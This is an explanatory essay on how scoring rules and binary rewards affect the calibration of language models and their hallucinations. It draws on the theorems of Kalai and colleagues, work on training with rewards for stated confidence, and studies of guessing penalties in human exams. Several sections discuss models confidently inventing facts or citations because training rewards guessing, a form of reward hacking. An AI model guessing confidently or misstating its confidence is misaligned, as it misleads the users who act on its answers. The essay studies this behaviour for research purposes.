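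Every sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for a yes/no event is a weighted average of threshold decisions, and the rules differ only in their weights. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues studied this way of building scoring rules in 1966, and Schervish later generalized it. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score uses the uniform average, while the log score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

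A trainer who adopts RLCR thus avoids choosing a single error penalty, but must still judge which thresholds matter. Equal weights would suit a system whose users range evenly from those who want any guess at all to those who want near certainty. To emphasize both extremes, Wu and colleagues also try the log score's weights, cut off at a small distance ε from each end. Up to scaling and a constant, the result is a log score with a correctness bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε). If stated confidence must lie between 1% and 99%, that bonus is about 4.6, the minimum that the condition on λ requires. A log score is therefore safe if the range of q is restricted and the bonus is large enough.

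Without the rescaling by 1 − t, a uniform average gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The loss for a confident error is then unlimited, but the honest report is still best and likelier answers still score higher. So the scoring rule doesn't have to limit the penalty for wrong answers. Log loss causes trouble because it has an unlimited penalty for correct answers given with low confidence.

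### What the theorems assume

These results describe the responses with the highest expected reward. Whether a trained model produces them depends on the grader, the model's ability to estimate its chances of being correct, and the training method.

In the formulas, p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is certain of its answer maximizes its expected reward by stating 90% confidence. Errors that affect some answers more than others can also change which answer has the highest expected reward. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could destabilize training on mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

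Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is. The relevant p is then the share of correct answers among all the cases that the model can't tell apart. If it can't distinguish any of its correct answers from its incorrect ones, the best it can do is state its overall accuracy every time.

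The reward is higher for a model that can tell which questions it is more likely to get right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Stating 60% throughout earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% on the first half and 30% on the second earns (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The gain of 0.09 is the variance of p across the questions. But the theorem doesn't show that a model can learn to tell these questions apart, or that what it learns will carry over to questions unlike those in training.

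The third assumption, that training finds the maximum, can fail even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. One cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question. Suppose all the sampled responses to a question give the same answer, half with 60% confidence and half with 80%, and that answer is right on 70% of such questions. When the answer is right, the Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.06. When it is wrong, they are 0.36 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The division therefore magnifies the training signal from right answers more than twice as much as the signal from wrong ones.

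Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trace overconfidence to this imbalance, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give a formula for the confidence that the distorted updates favour when groups are large. In this example it is

(0.7/0.06) / (0.7/0.06 + 0.3/0.14) ≈ 0.84.

Once the reports have risen to around 84%, with the same spread, the imbalance is greater and the favoured confidence rises above 92%. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which used a log score, the reports ended at the most extreme values available. Subtracting the group mean without dividing preserves the honest target, and Damani and colleagues trained RLCR that way. Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another.

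Training can also stall because a model rarely outputs the right confidence value. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that training's push on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. If a model outputs "95%" in 99 of 100 responses when the calibrated confidence is 30%, the total push across all values is at most 2% of the gap between the best and worst expected rewards. This starting point is realistic, because fewer than 5% of responses from the three open models they examined stated a confidence below 50%.

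Improving accuracy can also conflict with improving calibration during training, although the best response has both. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, consider an overconfident model whose correct responses tend to be its more confident ones. Making correct responses more likely raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. Their proof holds the accuracy term in the calibration loss fixed, so it ignores that higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

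Their remedy is to reward the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own part of the response. The confidence reward then gives the model no direct incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. But it penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's accuracy with the correctness of the individual response. With equal weights and a group accuracy of 60%, the target is about 80% for correct responses and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its responses are correct then minimizes its average distance by stating 80%, even though its accuracy is 60%. Squaring the distance would make 60% the best confidence to state.

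*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that when abstaining is one of the actions a model can choose, gradient training can also miss the optimum and drift toward answering no questions.

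## From the scoring argument to an explanation of hallucination

Binary scoring can't be the whole explanation of hallucination, because models already make up facts such as people's birthdays after pretraining, before they have received any reward for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it is. Their account has two stages. In the first, which they support with theorems, pretraining produces false statements. In the second, accuracy-based scoring keeps later training from removing them. This second stage depends largely on how companies develop their models.

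### Errors from error-free text

False text on the internet is one source of a language model's false statements. To show that it isn't the only one, Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text. They then link generating valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can be used to make this judgment, by classifying a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this method classifies texts poorly, the model must also generate errors.

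Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training distribution p gives no probability to errors. The model gives them a total probability err, which is its error rate. The judging test draws half its examples from p and half uniformly from the errors, and the judge calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the judge gets a share err_iiv of this test wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

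err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the texts above the threshold. The gap is the same for the texts at or below the threshold, since each distribution adds up to 1.

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. The first is labeling an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

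If the judge instead rejects valid texts, let b be the total probability that the training distribution gives to texts at or below the threshold. These rejections add b/2 to err_iiv. The model gives these texts a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can fall on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

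Suppose the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The true date and "I don't know" are both valid, which leaves 364 errors. Each date gets probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything. It is wrong on the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

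The theorem is consistent with a model that never errs because it answers "I don't know" to everything. Santosh Vempala raised this case as an objection in a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, and answered it with δ, the last term of the bound. If the training text always gives the date, the abstaining model puts all its probability on a response that the text never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore implies that, on facts it can't learn, a model must either make errors or depart from the frequencies in its training text.

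Pretraining tends to keep the departure small. If a model gives the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would lower its pretraining loss, and δ is the slope of the loss under that rescaling. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss. Real training only approximates a minimum, so δ is likely to be small, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular model.

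### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into something one could estimate from the training data. Count the questions that the data answer exactly once and divide by N, the number of training examples. This is the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

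The people whose birthdays appeared once matter because they indicate how much is missing from the sample, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a sample concern people who come up only once, then roughly a fifth of further mentions will concern people who aren't in the sample at all. The errors fall on these absent people, and models may well have memorized the birthdays that appeared once.

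The proof by Kalai and colleagues depends on treating the missing people's true birthdays as if they were drawn after training. This is allowed because training can't use an answer that never appeared. However the judge classifies those dates, it is then wrong half the time on average. Doubling what these mistakes add to its overall error rate gives the share of missing people.

The 20% is an approximation for very large samples. With a million training examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms reduce the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a hundred million, it is about 18%. No general argument could raise the bound much above the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to it. The algorithm memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does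 and otherwise guesses at random.

That algorithm also shows why adding abstentions to the training text does not cure hallucination. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as the writers did, and the writer of an obituary had no reason to write it because they knew the date.

Missing facts are only one source of error. Authors repeat the titles of their publications in many places, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lower bound on errors allows for this, and suggest that the network stores references poorly compared with a database. A clearer example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because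 the pronoun is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

### From origin to persistence

Later training could still remove the errors. Post-training no longer has to match the frequencies of the training text, so δ can grow, and OpenAI's measurements show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Vempala said in the same talk that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't because most influential benchmarks give a model that guesses a higher score than an otherwise identical one that abstains.

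The links in this chain have very different kinds of support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| A calibrated model errs on facts it can't learn | Theorem |
| Pretrained models are roughly calibrated | Argument from the loss, and measurements of some models |
| Many real facts have no learnable pattern | Assumption, plausible for birthdays |
| Binary scoring favours guessing over abstaining | Theorem |
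| Influential benchmarks mostly use binary scoring | A review of ten benchmarks |
| Developers follow these scores closely enough to preserve guessing | Claim about companies, not directly tested |
| Different scoring would reduce hallucination in released models | Prediction |

The 2025 abstract does not clearly separate the two stages. In it, Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training and testing that favour guesses over admissions of doubt, which sounds like a claim about where hallucinations come from. They are more careful in OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, where they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". On that account, scoring explains only why the errors persist.

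*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that binary grading amplifies a baseline of unavoidable hallucination. This can be tested, because a model's hallucination rate should rise during training on a binary reward if scoring amplifies errors, but should only fail to drop as far as it could if scoring merely preserves them. The preprint is compatible with both, since it says that post-training may make some hallucinations worse.

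Some false answers have little to do with either stage. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", which leaves Enrico Fermi, but a model may still answer Albert Einstein because relativity and Einstein often occur together. When the only options were the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked separately.

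The model had to pick one of the two scientists, so a preference for guessing over abstaining can't explain why it picked the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues could classify such cases as errors of a poor model. But changing how tests score abstentions would help prevent these errors only if the model had some sign that it was about to make one.

### Guessing without a chooser

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They object that "guessing" implies an alternative, and a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) has none. It computes one token after another and, in their words, "does not choose between answering and not answering". They also argue that nothing inside the model corresponds to not knowing, because a weak statistical pattern doesn't register as a gap. On this view, hallucination follows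 from the architecture, and rewards can only change its style.

A model does only produce tokens, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and reinforcement learning changes how often the model produces it. In the GRPO example from the background section, the update made "October" more likely and "I don't know" less likely through arithmetic on rewards, which doesn't require anything inside the model to weigh the options. Words like "incentive" and "guess" are shorthand for this process, just as biologists say a plant has an incentive to grow towards light.

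Ackermann and Emanuilov nearly grant this. They write that incentives may reduce how often a model guesses, and that a model can learn abstention as a linguistic pattern. A hallucination rate is a frequency, so that concession covers most of what Kalai and colleagues need. Their remaining objection is that the model will abstain on the wrong questions, because it has no way to detect its own ignorance.

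Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments don't settle this. They attached a model to a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each answer against a structured database and forces an abstention if the answer fails. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. The filter worked, but a filter that passes only answers it can verify will block false ones whatever causes them. They also report that, without the oracle, the model still gave some false answers after prompting or fine-tuning had made abstention available. These measures therefore didn't eliminate hallucination, but they may have reduced it.

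### Whether a model can tell what it knows

The remaining, more serious objection is that if a model can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, a better reward can do little to teach it when to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem traces errors to a failure to tell valid texts from invalid ones. A model with that failure may still be able to tell that it doesn't know the answer. In the birthday example, the model can't rank the 365 dates, but its even probabilities are a sign of ignorance that training could connect to "I don't know". OpenAI's announcement gives a similar example of a small model that knows no Māori. That model can safely abstain on every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

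Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing anything, a model scores every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

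The difference helped predict whether a question had an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the lean towards answering was stronger on the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over models and datasets. Yet the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the internal activity of the parts most involved in this decision was right about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own lean. The models' internal activity therefore contained usable information that their answers didn't reflect, which contradicts the claim that a transformer has no internal correlate of ignorance.

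It is less clear how far this extends to birthdays. The unanswerable questions in these tests had no definite answer, or came with a passage that lacked the answer. A question about a private person's birthday has an answer and looks just like one about a celebrity's, so the model would have to recognize that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work, by Kadavath and colleagues among others, that found signals of factual accuracy in models' answers and internal activity. These signals are imperfect, and they may not be strong enough on the questions where hallucination does the most harm.

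Without such a signal, the reward would still have an effect, but a crude one. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and can't tell which. With an error penalty of 1, answering everything earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the best policy is to abstain on everything. That removes the correct answers along with the false ones. If the model gets 60% right, the best policy is to answer everything, and all the false answers remain. A scoring rule can reduce errors selectively only to the extent that the model can tell its correct answers from its false ones.

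*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and misplaced incentives as contributors to hallucination but don't measure their effects separately. Their theory is consistent with incentives causing most hallucination or very little of it.

### From benchmark scores to released models

Benchmark scores are not normally used as training rewards, so benchmarks can preserve hallucination only if developers keep the versions of a model that guess. Kalai and colleagues offer no study of developers' decisions to show that this happens, and Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

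They do show that a developer can face the trade-off. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without their check that two answers agree. The check cut its accuracy from 71% to 61% and its share of wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but this result doesn't show whether developers do look only at accuracy.

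OpenAI's releases provide a partial counterexample. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lost accuracy on this test by abstaining more. The newer model may have scored higher on other benchmarks, so this is weak evidence about selection in general, but it shows that the pressure to guess can be overcome.

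The size of the pressure also depends on the kind of question. Suppose two models differ only on 10% of a benchmark's questions, where one guesses blindly and the other abstains. If these are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy, which could easily change a ranking. If they are questions about birthdays, it adds less than 0.03 points. On a test the size of SimpleQA, the standard error of a model's accuracy is up to about 0.8 points, so nobody comparing two separately trained models would see the gain from guessing birthdays.

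Selection by accuracy therefore can't directly favour inventing birthdays. It can favour guessing on questions where guesses often succeed, but to explain invented birthdays, the habit would have to spread to questions where guesses almost always fail. The same problem arises in RLVR, even though the reward there really is binary and the objection about benchmarks doesn't apply. Most of that training concerns mathematics and code, while many of the best-known hallucinations concern people, publications and events. Guessing could plausibly spread from one kind of question to another, but neither the theorems nor the arithmetic of scoring implies that it does.

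A rival explanation does not depend on binary scores. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, mentions experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. If the people who compare responses for preference training share that preference, the learned reward would favour confident guesses even if every benchmark penalized errors. Changing the benchmarks would then fix only part of the problem.

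### Where a wrong answer costs nothing

In some uses, a model should guess. Suppose a programmer has a reliable set of tests and can discard any program that fails them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, then 100 attempts have about a 99.4% chance of producing at least one working program. A model that abstained because it was only 5% confident would be useless here. Wrong attempts use only computing time, so an error penalty near zero is correct and the binary reward matches the user's interests.

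Kalai and colleagues accept this, and they propose instructing the model to make its best guess when the penalty is zero. They object that models are "always in exam mode" and use the same policy in settings where nobody checks the answers.

This narrows the objection to binary rewards in RLVR. Training needs a checker, and for code the user often has one too. For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the trainer has a reference answer that the user lacks, which is usually why the user is asking. A model trained with a checker and used without one will guess when it shouldn't, even though the reward was a reasonable way to teach it to solve problems. The problem is the mismatch between training and use, which a trainer could correct either by changing the reward or by telling the model whether a checker is available.

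### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. If it were inevitable for all language models, changing the score could affect how much they hallucinate but could not eliminate it. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood because it replies "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator can't handle. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

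Several authors have claimed to prove the opposite. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in 2024 that for any language model one can define a world, meaning a function that assigns the correct output to every input, in which the model is wrong infinitely often. The proof counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Suzuki and colleagues replied that infinitely many errors can still be rare. They showed that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of encountering an error arbitrarily small.

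Imamura defines a hallucination as a wrong "yes" or "no", so abstentions don't count. If a computer program has to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently rich domain, such as whether a given program will ever finish running, some of its answers must be wrong. This follows from the undecidability results of the 1930s. If the program may abstain, it can avoid all errors, but only by leaving some questions that have answers unanswered.

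His example is a set of axioms strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, as the usual axioms of arithmetic are. Some statements follow from the axioms and others contradict them. Logicians proved long ago that no computable procedure separates these two sets, so no program can say "yes" to every statement of the first kind and "no" to every statement of the second. An error-free program must therefore abstain on at least one statement that the axioms settle. This obstacle does not arise in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone. The result does not show how often a real model errs, and it does not apply to questions about birthdays, which are not undecidable.

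Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, gives a less formal argument that is closer to ordinary use. He accepts that a model can correct false memories of its training data, but argues that it can't rule out false generalizations, because the future may differ from anything in the data. Abstaining on everything outside the data would avoid these errors, but it would also prevent correct generalizations. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. A separate error detector wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector has to generalize too.

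The two sides' claims are mostly compatible. A system that never states a falsehood is possible, as the database and calculator show, but not if it must answer as broadly as people expect of a language model. Developers therefore have to choose how many correct answers to give up for fewer false ones. An error penalty sets that trade-off, while binary scoring favours answering everything.

Bowen Xu's argument does expose a weakness in the phrase "abstain when uncertain". He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, expects this to continue, and is then slaughtered. On the morning of its slaughter, the turkey has more evidence than ever that it will be fed and no reason to be uncertain. A model in the same position would be confident enough to answer at any threshold below 100%, and its answer would be false. Penalizing errors would teach it to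 abstain only if similar failures had occurred in training.

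## Evidence from human examinations

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff on written ones. A bluff is often more specific than what the student knows. For example, a student who could honestly say only "sometime in autumn" might write "September 30". Examiners have long tried to discourage guessing by penalizing errors, so there is evidence on how people respond to such penalties.

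### The correction for guessing

The traditional penalty is called formula scoring. If every question has k options, a student with R right answers and W wrong ones scores

R − W/(k − 1),

and blanks count for nothing. With five options, a wrong answer costs a quarter of a point. A blind guess is right one time in five, so on average it earns 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0, the same as a blank.

In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, Massengill and Shuford (1966) explain where the formula comes from. Suppose a student knows K of the N answers and guesses blindly at the rest. On average, R = K + (N − K)/k. If the student answers everything, N = R + W, and solving for K gives the formula. The corrected score therefore estimates how many answers the student knew. On a five-option test, someone who knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses at the other 40 should get about 8 of those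 right, for a corrected score of 68 − 32/4 = 60.

The estimate is wrong when students don't fit these assumptions. If the student can rule out one wrong option on each of the 40 questions, the corrected score averages 62.5. If the student is confidently mistaken about all 40, the score is 60 − 40/4 = 50, though the student knows 60 answers. Even with blind guessing, luck typically moves the score by about 3 points in either direction. Massengill and Shuford thought that real students would very rarely meet the formula's conditions.

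They also argued that, contrary to common belief, students can guess on questions without printed options. A student who thinks of two possible answers has in effect turned the question into one with three options, the third being "something else". A language model for which October and November are both plausible answers is in the same position.

### The case against formula scoring

Formula scoring deducts L = 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer to a question with k options, which puts the answering threshold at 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. Students choosing among five options always give their favourite at least a 20% chance of being right, so by their own estimate a blank never has a higher expected score than that answer. A student who can rule out one option gains 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point on average by guessing among the other four. Ruling out three options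 raises the gain to 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, criticize formula scoring because its instructions usually discourage guessing, although guessing can't lower a rational student's expected score. A student who obeys the instructions can therefore score lower than an equally knowledgeable student who ignores them. They also argue that it is very hard to write good instructions for students who aren't fully rational or who have goals other than maximizing their expected score. They endorse counting only right answers, which is binary scoring, because it discourages omissions and is less sensitive to students' motives and to how well they judge their own uncertainty.

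Another problem is that the penalty can change the ranking of students only if some of them leave questions blank, and blanks reflect temperament as well as knowledge. If everyone answers every question, the corrected score equals (kR − N)/(k − 1), which depends only on the number of right answers, so it ranks students exactly as binary scoring does.

### Who leaves questions blank

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women practice questions from a history test. Without a penalty for wrong answers, every participant answered every question, as the theory predicts. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly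 worse.

*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) found a similar pattern in 9,906 tests from a mathematics contest for schoolchildren in Madrid. A correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong one 0. A blank earned 0 on the first 13 questions and 1 on the last 12. Each question had five options, so a blind guess averaged 1 point, the same as a blank on the last 12. On those questions, answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, as under formula scoring.

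Students left an average of 0.65 of the first 13 questions blank (5%) and 4.82 of the last 12 (40%). Some of these blanks did not lower the expected score, since a student with no idea of the answer does as well on average by taking the certain point as by guessing. But girls left 5.40 of the last 12 blank and boys 4.51. Girls ranked about 51 places lower than boys on average on the first part, and this gap grew by about 10 places. The extra gap in blanks appeared among the stronger students and was not significant among the weaker ones.

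Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that risk aversion, a preference for a certain result over a gamble with the same average, was the main reason. They measured it by asking students how sure they had needed to be before answering when a blank was worth a point. This is close to asking students about the behaviour the study was trying to explain, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel acknowledge that confidence also affects the answers. The result is better evidence of general caution than of risk aversion in particular.

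Caution doesn't always lower scores. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomized which questions carried penalties for wrong answers in an economics exam taken by more than 500 Spanish undergraduates. Women outscored men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

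The conflicting results may partly reflect which questions students skip, because a cautious student who skips only near-hopeless questions loses almost nothing. Under a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, leaving ten questions blank lowers the expected score by about 0.6 points if the student had a 25% chance of getting each one right, and by 3.75 points if the chance was 50%.

### Exams that dropped the penalty

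The College Board, the American organization that runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, has dropped penalties for wrong answers from both. According to College Board (2010) instructions, AP exams would stop deducting these points in May 2011. In the announcement, reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, the College Board called both scoring methods valid and explained that AP's worldwide growth required more versions of each exam. A spokesperson said in Silver Chips' *College Board changes scoring of AP exams* that counting only right answers made it easier to compare the difficulty of different versions.

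The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. In March 2014, the College Board announced that it would end this penalty, and PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT* gave 2016 as the year of the change. According to Adams (2014), in *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs*, the aim was to remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the subject.

Other important exams have kept penalties for wrong answers. Turkey's university admissions test has one, and Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in its quantitative tracks. The Spanish exam that selects doctors for specialist training also has one, according to Iriberri and Rey-Biel.

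The College Board removed penalties for wrong answers from the SAT and AP for measurement reasons. An examiner wants to find out what a student knows, and nobody will act on the student's individual answers. Users do act on a language model's answers, so the College Board's decision is weak evidence against penalizing a model for wrong ones.

### Asking students for probabilities

Some researchers wanted students to give probabilities instead of single answers. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued for this in 1965, and *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes his claim that "Partial knowledge exists" and that detecting it is necessary and feasible. In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill described strictly proper scoring rules for tests, under which students maximize their expected score only by reporting their honest probabilities.

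Reported probabilities can separate knowledge from guessing. One student may be certain of option A, while another gives it a 40% chance and the other two options 30% each. Both mark A on an ordinary test, and both should mark it under formula scoring. Massengill and Shuford compared several scoring systems and found that only reported probabilities reliably distinguished such cases.

The statistician Leonard Savage also saw an educational benefit. He wrote in 1971 that ordinary tests encourage "the vice of acting and speaking as though we were certain" about things that we merely think likely. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (Harrison, Ross and Swarthout, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Kalai and colleagues now make a similar complaint about tests for language models.

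Harrison and colleagues tried the idea on an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from eight candidates. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes how some participants could spread 80 tokens over the eight answers and earned $2 for placing all of them on the right one. Women scored lower than men in the traditional format and higher with tokens. But the two formats measure different things. The token score is based on earnings and rewards people for matching their bets to their knowledge, so the result doesn't show that women solved more of the puzzles.

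Probability-based marking has nevertheless remained a specialist practice. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes its use in some university programmes that teach decision-making under uncertainty. Savage expected it to take more time per question. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) notes that most methods of measuring partial knowledge require new instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. These obstacles matter less for a language model, which can easily add a number to its answer, but getting that number right is difficult.

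### Paying people to be accurate

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments outside an exam setting, with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This is an error penalty of 1, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The other participants' pay did not depend on their answers.

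The table shows the participants who had no access to AI advice. The last column is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 27% | 34% |

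Participants declined to answer more often in all three experiments when accuracy affected their pay, but the increase was statistically significant only in Study 3, which reminded them of the payment at every question. In that study, wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and right answers by only 1. A penalty should have this effect if people have some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong.

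Even so, the paid participants in Study 3 answered too often. They gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they lost about half a cent per question and would have done better to decline every question. Many students in the Madrid contest, by contrast, seem to have been too cautious. People adjust to penalties, but they don't reliably find the threshold for answering that maximizes their score.

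The experiments compare people who were paid for right answers and penalized for wrong ones with people who received no payment. No group earned $0.10 for right answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, the equivalent of a binary reward. Such a payment would probably have made people decline less often than no payment did, so adding a penalty to a binary reward may have a larger effect than the table suggests.

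Marcoccia and colleagues mainly studied AI advice. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong and let some participants see its answers. In the same three experiments, these participants declined to answer only 1% or 2% of the time when unpaid and 2% to 8% when paid. Across the unpaid groups, the share of right answers was 9.2% with advice and 27.5% without. A model that guesses when it should abstain can therefore lead its users to stop abstaining too, at least when its advice is as bad as it was here. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right.

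### From students to models

Formula scoring has the same weakness for models as for students, because the arithmetic of guessing is the same. A question about a birthday has 365 possible answers, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would cancel the expected gain from blind guessing. A model with even a slight hint about the date would still score higher on average by naming one than by leaving the question unanswered. To discourage such guesses, the penalty has to reflect the harm a wrong answer does rather than the odds of a lucky guess.

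The findings on risk aversion are harder to apply to language models. Reinforcement learning makes responses with a higher average reward more likely, and it has no obvious equivalent of a student's dislike of gambling with marks. It also has no obvious equivalent of test anxiety, which examiners have to consider. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that students were less anxious when they could cross out options they believed to be wrong than when they faced ordinary penalties.

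A model can still acquire a cautious or reckless habit from earlier training, so two models with the same knowledge could get different scores on a test with penalties, just as two students could. This is a drawback if the test is meant to measure only knowledge, but useful if it is meant to help someone choose a model to rely on, because that choice should depend on when each model answers as well as on what it knows.

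Budescu and Bar-Hillel's concern about poor judgement of uncertainty applies more directly to models, because a model's estimate of its chance of being correct can be wrong, just as a student's can.

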